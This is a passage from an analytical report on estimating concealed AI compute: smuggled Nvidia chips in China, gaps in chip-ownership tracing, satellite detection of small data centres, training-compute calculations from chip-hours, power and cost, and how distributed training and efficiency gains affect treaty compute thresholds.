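A rate borrowed from tax evasion is also a weak guide to chip smuggling. The formula uses the share of *chips* detected, which may be quite different from the share of smugglers caught. If large schemes attract more attention, the undetected ones are mostly small, and the true total could be near the bottom of the range. But recent smuggling has had less time to become public. The US Commerce Department stopped shipments to Supermicro's customer long before prosecutors made their accusations public, and investigators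 may know of other schemes they have not yet announced.

### Counting the sellers

Epoch AI made a second estimate of the number of smuggled chips from the market inside China, where selling them is legal. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that more than 70 distributors were advertising restricted chips online. A month later the *New York Times* found almost 100 shops that claimed to sell them. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

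For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, which gives 120,000 chips a year. The simulated total is higher because a few very large sellers raise the average well above the midpoint.

Fewer reporters counted sellers in 2025, so Epoch AI widened the range for that year to between 20 and 200. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States restricted even the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips entered China in those months, and that one seller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million worth. Epoch AI assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips passed through such sellers, and scaled up the total to include chips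 users imported for themselves.

Epoch AI also assumed in its simulation that market conditions affect all sellers' volumes, but that each seller's volume varies individually too. Treating the volumes as independent would have made the estimated range too narrow, because high and low values would mostly cancel out, while giving every seller the same volume would have made it too wide. The median estimate was 700,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

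### Combining the two estimates

Epoch AI averaged the two simulations, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock of AI computing power and a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's AI computing power.

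The combined range is narrower than either of the ranges it came from. It is close to what independent errors would produce if the diversion estimate had 60 per cent of the weight. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the same weights would give a range of about 200,000 to 1.9 million. The errors are probably partly correlated. Five of the smaller cases are evidence for both estimates, and some of the servers that the *Financial Times* found on sale may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment, so one mistaken report could affect both estimates. Epoch AI averaged the estimates instead of adding them, so this overlap does not count any chips twice.

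Averaging also raised the median. The diversion estimate of 530,000 had 60 per cent of the weight, but the combined figure of 660,000 is closer to the resale estimate of 700,000 because both simulations include a small chance of very high totals. Averaging on a logarithmic scale with the same weights would give about 590,000.

Epoch AI considers it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000 H100e. That is a little too confident, since its diversion estimate alone leaves roughly a one-in-five chance of a lower figure if the distribution is lognormal.

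### Other estimates and mixed units

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, had already estimated smuggling for 2024. Its 2025 report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, gives a median of about 140,000 chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The simulation included two smuggling routes: shell companies that bought small batches from resellers in other countries, and real cloud companies that acted as fronts, buying in bulk and sending on part of what they received.

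CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Listings that gave a quantity averaged about 1,200 chips for complete servers and 400 for separate cards. These figures implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024. CNAS warns that the data are patchy and probably unreliable. Many sellers worked with several distributors, so some may have been advertising the same chips.

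Trade records show far less. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, equivalent to roughly 500 chips at $25,000 each. Mislabelling may partly explain the low figure. CNAS cites sellers who described shipments as tea or toys.

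The estimates for 2024 look further apart in H100e than in chips:

| Median for 2024 | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| Difference | 24% | 54% |

About half of the gap in computing power comes from different assumptions about which chips the smugglers carried. Epoch AI assumed that 83 per cent were H100s or H200s and most of the rest older A100s, whereas CNAS put the share of newer chips at 67 per cent. Epoch AI counts an A100 as about 0.3 H100e and a B200, from the next generation, as about 2.5.

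The type of chip matters even more for 2025. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated that smugglers brought in 216,000 chips that year, equal to 312,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimated 280,000 chips, equal to 480,000 H100e if, as it assumed, about half were B200s or B300s. The broad agreement among the three estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because Epoch AI took part of its resale model from CNAS and ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 started from CNAS's figure for 2024.

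### Production minus known owners

Koopmanschap and Barten instead start from the world's total stock of chips. They take the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's data and subtract the 15.7 million traced to owners and the 1.12 million attributed to China, which leaves 3.36 million.

These are almost certainly H100e, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which puts the total at about 20 million H100e. The smuggling study implies a similar total of 22 million, of which 660,000 H100e is 3 per cent.

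Confusing H100e with chip counts can make chips seem to be missing when none are. Suppose a company buys 400,000 B200s and truthfully declares 400,000 chips. If an analyst's sales data record the purchase as 1 million H100e and the analyst reads that as 1 million chips, they will conclude that 600,000 are missing. National totals in FLOP/s cause a similar problem. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so an analyst who mistakes an 8-bit total for a 16-bit one will infer about twice as many chips as there are.

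The "traced" figure of 15.7 million is itself an estimate, because nobody followed individual chips to their buyers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, about half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips between 2023 and 2025 came from five large technology companies. Epoch AI estimated each company's share of those chips from analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending, and it estimated Nvidia's sales to China from reported revenue there.

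Smuggled chips would not appear in Nvidia's reported Chinese revenue. According to Epoch AI's smuggling study, almost 300,000 H100e is a quarter of the computing power that China imported legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million H100e from those sources. The ownership data attribute a similar amount, 1.12 million, to China, so that figure seems to exclude smuggled chips. Most smuggled chips are probably among the 3.36 million H100e with other owners. They would make up a fifth of that group at Epoch AI's median estimate and almost half at the top of its range. The two methods are therefore compatible, but the group is too large to narrow the smuggling range.

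### Is the residual a ceiling?

Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further tracing would put an upper bound of roughly a million chips on the largest hidden cluster. The current data leave 3.36 million unaccounted for, or 4.5 million with China's share included.

Even if the tracing went as they expect, an error of 5 per cent in the world total would be another million H100e. According to Epoch AI, the ownership data begin in 2022 and cover products from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, so they omit chips that companies bought earlier and those from smaller designers such as Cambricon. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately exclude gaming chips and ordinary processors, and leave open whether these could be used to break an agreement.

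A known owner can also hide chips, which is a larger problem. Megaspeed was a known Nvidia customer, but it was unclear where its chips had gone. A government could also order its own companies to hand over chips before a treaty began, without smuggling any. The 1.12 million H100e attributed to China have known owners in a broad sense, but an inspector could not tell from this which buildings they are in.

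A million H100e is probably far too high as a limit on a single cluster. At Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100e, a cluster that size would need about a gigawatt, as much as a large power station supplies. A government would struggle to hide such a site. The figure is more useful as a rough guide to how many chips might be spread among many small sites, though the actual number could be higher.

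### Searching for the sites

Searching for data centres has located far fewer chips than tracing who owns the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified sites holding 15 per cent of the world total, or about 3 million H100e, in a search that concentrated on the largest sites. *Coverage*, also by Epoch AI, estimates that an earlier Epoch AI catalogue included 10 to 20 per cent of the world's computing power in clusters as of early 2025, but only about 2 per cent of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China.

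404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many data centres below 100 megawatts are obscure and could together hold a significant amount of computing power. Even after researchers have fully analysed a site, they may not know who is using it.

Data centres can be distinguished in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100e may have a building of only 2,000 square metres, but it needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider a row of towers beside such a small building suspicious. A site with 1,000 H100e can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and one with 100 H100e needs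 only ordinary air-conditioning units.

A test by the researcher Joshua Clymer fits this pattern. His classifier, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

This result supports the idea that large sites are easier to find, but it does not establish a sharp limit at 10 megawatts. None of the missed sites was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier might work well at 6 megawatts. Four misses are also a small sample, since a classifier that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

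The test also did not involve owners who were trying to hide their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that, with active concealment, nobody could exclude the possibility of secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. A government could also divide a million H100e among 200 sites of 5,000, each needing about 5 megawatts, although this would make it harder to use them all for one training run. Inspectors would then have many innocent sites to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that use more than 0.1 megawatts, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone.

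### Hidden chips in *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project tried to estimate how many chips China could hide from a future agreement with the United States. Its July 2026 scenario, which *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation, not a prediction, describes the two countries regulating AI jointly. The countries would control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them all to data centres that both sides could inspect.

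The forecasters whose model is quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* estimate that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence" of a violation, though the United States might still have strong suspicions. This is an 80 per cent range, with a median of 1.5 million H100e. The forecasters assume that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both governments carry out their plans competently. Their estimate does not account for the chance that the United States would find the chips later.

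A stock of 1.5 million H100e would be about 7 per cent of today's world total. In the scenario it is less than 1 per cent, because the forecasters expect the world to have about 200 million H100e by the start of 2029. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has only about 500,000.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the scenario, describes how inspectors would find the rest. Most chips would be in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors could trace the others through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. According to the essay, the two methods would locate 98.5 per cent of the chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent is slightly above the top of the range in the quoted passage, so it is closer to a worst case than to a best estimate.

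Locating 98.5 per cent of computing power would be far more than outsiders can manage now. Epoch AI has traced about 78 per cent to named owners and located 15 per cent. Inspectors with access to company records should do much better than researchers working from earnings reports. But if 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, that was already 3 per cent of the world total, twice the essay's estimate of the share that would stay hidden. The United States had not yet adopted the plan's stricter policies, and some owners might declare smuggled chips once an agreement was in force. The 1.5 per cent estimate therefore depends heavily on American enforcement improving before the agreement begins.

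One critic in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* argued that even a small hidden share could be dangerous. If a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, 1.5 million H100e could run more than a million simulated brains. The critic also asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the methods the agreement had banned. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that ideas spread to covert projects but computing power does not, which is why the plan relies on expanding the monitored stock while restricting new methods. The reply addresses how far ahead the legal projects would be, but not whether the hidden stock could be dangerous by itself. The estimate of a million brains is very uncertain, since nobody knows how much computing power a simulated brain would need.

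Other critics think the plan exaggerates the risk of covert projects, partly because hidden chips would wear out. One suggested that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If both figures are right, most of the original chips would have failed by then, and the project would have to keep obtaining replacements while inspectors watched the factories.

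## Training compute, estimated from chips, electricity and money

A secret training run can leave fewer traces than a secret chip factory, because it may use declared chips in a known data centre. Outsiders can still calculate how much training a given number of chips, amount of electricity or budget would allow. They know the coefficients for this better than those for chip output, because some developers have published details of their own runs. The main difficulty is again the diversion share, because analysts rarely know how much of a data centre's time or a company's budget went to one run.

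### One run measured three ways

The basic formula is

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

The earlier example of 10,000 chips at 40 per cent utilisation fits Nvidia H100s, which reach about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the total is

10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

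The run takes 21.6 million chip-hours. At Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of 10 megawatts for 10,000 chips, it uses 21.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $43 million.

Epoch AI made the same three estimates for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It estimated that the training run used 246 million H100-hours and 310 GWh of electricity and cost $490 million, or about $2 and 1.26 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour. Epoch AI calculated the cost twice, once from rental prices and once from depreciation and electricity, and got $490 million both times. The match supports the price per chip-hour but not the number of chip-hours, because both calculations used the same number, which Epoch AI based largely on vague public statements by xAI.

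The estimate of Grok 4's training compute does not quite fit these figures. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch AI's data, lists it as about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. To do that in 246 million chip-hours, the chips would have had to run at 57 per cent utilisation, above the 30 to 50 per cent that Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives as typical. One of the two estimates may be wrong, or xAI may have done part of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast.

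### Working backwards

An outsider usually knows only one of the three quantities and has to infer the compute from it. The table varies one assumption at a time in the example of 10,000 H100s. The price range and the budget shares come from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026).

| Unknown | Plausible range | Implied compute (10<sup>25</sup> FLOP) |
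|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 30–50% | 2.3–3.9 |
| Average power per chip | 1.0–1.3 kW | 2.4–3.1 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50–$3.00 | 2.1–4.1 |
| Share of research computing budget spent on final runs | 10–23% | 0.3–0.7 |

Once an analyst knows the number and type of chips, the main uncertainty is how they were used. Running for a year at 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s could perform 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Those operations could train a single model, train 20 smaller ones, or go entirely to answering users' questions. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that 44 per cent of OpenAI's computing goes on running finished models. Epoch AI estimates that five leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

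Electricity has the same problem, and the analyst also has to know whether a figure is a peak or an average. Epoch AI's formula gives a peak demand of 13.8 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, but average demand during training is about three-quarters of that, or 10.3 megawatts. An analyst estimating chips from the size of a substation should use the peak, and one with meter readings should use the average. Older chips that did half as many operations per kilowatt-hour would yield half the compute from the same 21.6 GWh.

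In an estimate from spending, the price of compute is uncertain by only a factor of two. Treating a whole research budget as the cost of one model causes a larger error. If the $43 million was everything a company spent on research computing, its final runs may have used less than a quarter of the compute in the example.

Outsiders can check utilisation when a developer publishes both the chip-hours and the size of the model. Language models learn from *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and each *parameter* (an adjustable number in the model) takes part in about six operations for every token:

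training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For models that use only part of their network for each token, the analyst counts only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The next table compares these compute estimates with published chip-hours from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) and, for Llama, from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). All four training runs used versions of the H100 with the same peak speed.

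| Model | Chip-hours | Operations (FLOP) | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 30.8 million | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 33% |
| Apertus-70B | about 6 million | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 29% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | about 1.4 million | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 24% |

Average utilisation is 30 per cent, the same figure that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended for language models in an early guide to these calculations. Epoch AI has found only weak evidence that utilisation is rising, so this coefficient is fairly stable. The 40 per cent in the worked example is therefore slightly high. At 30 per cent, the run would come to 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

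Published figures do not always agree so well. OpenAI reported that training its open model gpt-oss took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would give 2.2 to 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at typical utilisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives a figure of about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for the same model, which would require 67 per cent utilisation.

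### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's V3 model became the best-known example of a cheap training run. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The main stage took less than two months on 2,048 of these chips. DeepSeek multiplied the total hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour to get $5.576 million, so the dollar figure is a conversion of the chip-hours, not a record of what the company paid. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

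The reported number of hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculated about 2.5 million from the size of the model and its training data, 10 per cent below the reported figure. Its cost estimate was $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's, almost entirely because it used a lower price per hour. Outsiders can count the parameters because DeepSeek released the model, but they have to trust the company on the number of tokens. A developer could disguise a larger run by understating the tokens and the hours together, so that the two figures remained consistent.

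The dispute was about how much hardware DeepSeek had in total. SemiAnalysis estimated that it had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many more of the weaker H20s on order. It put the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, which also used them for trading. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* reported the estimate as 50,000 chips and treated it as undermining the claim that DeepSeek's model was cheap. OODA Loop quoted a SemiAnalysis figure of $1.3 billion for the servers.

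Both sets of figures could be right, because the $5.6 million is the cost of one run and the $1.6 billion is the cost of a stock of equipment. A run on 2,048 chips would occupy about 4 per cent of a fleet of 50,000 for two months. But an analyst who knew only the $1.6 billion, and converted it at $2 per chip-hour, would infer 800 million chip-hours, almost 290 times as many as the reported run. It would also be wrong to assume that anyone with $5.6 million could have produced the model, because much of the total spending went on plant and equipment and on finding out what worked, as it did in the Manhattan Project.

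Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6 per cent of research computing at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that disclosed their computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. If DeepSeek's share was within this range, its research computing for V3 would have cost about $25 million to $58 million at the same rental price.

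These shares are rough. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from FLOP, using the ranges of utilisation and price that an outsider would have to use. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one family of video models and would be about 12 per cent without it. Z.ai's true share may be lower because its disclosure leaves out spending on hardware the company owns.

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a timetable instead of a single dollar figure. Choosing one setting for a late stage of training took four parallel trials, each using 256 chips for 36 hours, or about 37,000 chip-hours in total. In another stage, an unstable cluster stretched less than a day of planned work over several days. A hidden project would have similar overheads, so it would use more computing in total than its final run alone.

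### How Epoch AI estimates undisclosed runs

If a developer publishes the size of a model and its training data, Epoch AI calculates the number of operations from those figures. Otherwise it uses the hardware formula, which it trusts less because it usually has to assume the utilisation. It gives each estimate one of three confidence levels, with 90 per cent ranges that extend by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. An estimate of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at the lowest level therefore has a range of about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

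Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores when it knows neither the model's size nor the hardware used. It takes models whose training compute is known, fits a curve relating compute to scores on each test, and reads off the compute that matches the score of the model in question. Epoch AI checked the method by leaving out models with known compute one at a time and estimating each one's compute from the rest. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent range from 1.1 to 5.0. For the Chinese model Qwen-2, the estimate was 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and the true figure was 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup>. For DeepSeek-V2, an unusually efficient model, the estimate was too high by a factor of 4.6.

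This check covers only models whose developers had disclosed enough to calculate the compute, and the estimates for secretive developers may be worse. In mid-2025 Epoch AI estimated from test scores that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The copy of Epoch's data in *Power & grid demand* has a revised figure of about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, six times as much. Neither figure comes from OpenAI, so it is unclear which is right, but at least one is wrong by more than the method's usual error.

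A developer's remarks about cost give a rough check. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI inferred that training used between 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a ninefold range.

Many closed models released in 2026 have no public estimate of their training compute. Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of open and closed models lists training compute but has no figure for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Developers rarely publish the details, and test scores have become a poor way to estimate compute. "Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before they answer, so a high score partly reflects computing done after training. Newer models also learn more from each operation, so a curve relating scores to compute in older models would overstate the compute used to train newer ones. For these reasons Epoch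 AI did not use test scores to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 or Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro.

A hidden run would be even harder to estimate, because an analyst would have only the inputs, with no published scores or public comments from a chief executive about its cost.

### Limits from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP

Whether an estimate of the inputs is good enough depends on the limit it has to police. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists two laws with higher thresholds, which require safety measures or disclosure instead of forbidding the training. The European Union's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup> and California's SB 53 uses 10<sup>26</sup>. The highest limit on Koopmanschap and Barten's list is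 10<sup>27</sup>. With the assumptions of the worked example, a 90-day run at each limit would need the following:

| Limit (FLOP) | H100s | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 320 | 0.3 MW | $1.4 million |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,200 | 3 MW | $14 million |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 32,000 | 32 MW | $140 million |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 320,000 | 320 MW | $1.4 billion |

Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e have been smuggled into China. In 90 days, all these chips together would fall slightly short of a 10<sup>27</sup> run at the low end of the range and could complete five at the high end. Better evidence about smuggling could therefore change the conclusion for the highest limit, 10<sup>27</sup>, but not for a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, because even the low estimate is enough for 900 such runs at once. To rule out a 10<sup>24</sup> run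 by counting chips, inspectors would have to account for all but 320 of the world's roughly 20 million H100e, or all but one in 60,000.

Chip-hours at a declared data centre are easier to account for. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s provide 21.6 million chip-hours, and a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP training run would use about 694,000 of them, or 3.2 per cent. If the operator kept the kind of register that Scher and Thiergart propose, inspectors would need to confirm what the chips were doing for about 97 per cent of the time to rule out such a run. A 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run could not be completed in those 90 days.

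It can be hard to tell whether even an announced model exceeded a compute limit. In its mid-2025 review, Epoch AI found 33 models that had probably used at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and another 22 that had probably used less but could not be confidently ruled out. Coverage is worse at lower limits. Epoch AI warns that for thresholds far below the largest runs, such as 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the number of published models could be four times its projections.

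The length of a run matters as much as the number of chips. Developers normally have little reason to train one model for very long, because a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake them. Rahman calculates that at recent rates of progress the longest worthwhile run lasts about four and a half months. Under an agreement that slowed progress, it would last about two years. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s could reach 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in four and a half months and 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> in two years. An agreement that slowed research would therefore let a single hidden run use about five times as much compute, although a longer run would give informants and inspectors more time to expose it.

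### Training spread across many sites

The draft agreement also requires owners to keep any group of chips larger than 16 H100e in a monitored facility. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the limit on chips supports the limit on training, but only if small groups of chips cannot work together.

Developers prefer to train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange updates over very fast connections. In newer methods, groups of chips at different sites each train their own copy of the model for a while and then average the changes. The sites exchange far less data, which may let them use much slower connections. Rahman concludes that a determined developer could use such methods to exceed all three of the paper's thresholds, with sites too small for any proposed registration rule to cover.

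Training spread across several sites costs more because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which wastes computing. This waste tends to increase with the number of sites, so the formula needs another factor below 1. Rahman estimates that a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP over ordinary internet connections would cost about three times as much as training in one place, and the extra cost rises steeply for larger runs.

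The evidence is much stronger for small runs than for large ones. The largest published run with these methods used 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, so a run of 10<sup>24</sup> would be about twice as large and one of 10<sup>26</sup> about 200 times. Rahman took the main efficiency figures from experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model and extrapolated them to up to 250 times as many copies. The calculations also assume that the developer has enough fresh training data and can keep the run undetected for up to two years. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures above 10<sup>26</sup> very uncertain.

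A ceiling based on the total stock of hidden chips remains valid, because ignoring the extra losses can only make it too high. But many sites that each escape notice could contribute to one model, so the size of the largest such site no longer sets a ceiling. Rahman therefore puts more weight on tracking chips, encouraging whistleblowers, limiting the memory and speed of unregistered hardware, and ordinary intelligence work. Dispersed projects need more chips for the same result, which makes a chip register more useful against them. Monitoring internet traffic would probably fail, because encryption hides its content and the volumes are small enough to disguise.

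At declared sites, inspectors could also restrict how much data passes in and out of each group of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit that lets the chips send text to users but keeps them from efficiently exchanging training updates with other groups. They doubt that inspectors could reliably tell training from other work by power use alone if a government was trying to deceive them.

### Less compute for the same capability

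A fixed limit on training compute restricts what a model can do less and less as training becomes more efficient, and efficiency is improving fast. The draft agreement cites a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, and Rahman uses the same rate for 2026. If that trend continued, a model that needs 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today would need 10<sup>24</sup> in about two years. The clusters that inspectors have to watch would shrink at the same rate.

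Other figures differ widely. Rahman assumes that efficiency would improve by only 50 per cent a year if research were tightly restricted. At that rate, the same tenfold saving would take almost six years. Progress can also come in jumps. The draft agreement cites an estimate that the invention of the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

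Comparisons between individual models suggest even faster change. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1-405B with about an eleventh of the chip-hours. V3 came out five months after Llama, and the usual trend would have predicted a saving of only about a third in that time. But two models are not enough to establish a rate. Meta may have built Llama inefficiently for its size, and DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning by training it on the output of another of its models. A hidden project could also train on a stronger model's output and save more compute than the trend implies.

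A model may also have used less training compute than its capability suggests. Denain, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points on a test of difficult science questions, but that recent models tend to do better than this trend predicts. In the copied Epoch AI data, GPT-5 has about a sixth of GPT-4.5's training compute, although it is newer and more capable.

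A developer can also make up for less training by using more computing for each answer. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, argues that a newer kind of training mainly helps models make use of longer answers, so much of the gain depends on computing done while the model runs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that his argument rests on thin data and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. If Ord is right, a hidden stock of chips could add to a model's abilities without further training. A government that stole a finished model would not need to train one.

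An analyst can therefore infer a minimum for capability from the ceiling on training compute more easily than a maximum. If hidden chips could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a competent project with access to published methods could probably match the best public model trained with that amount. An analyst cannot put an upper limit on capability without knowing which unpublished methods the project has.
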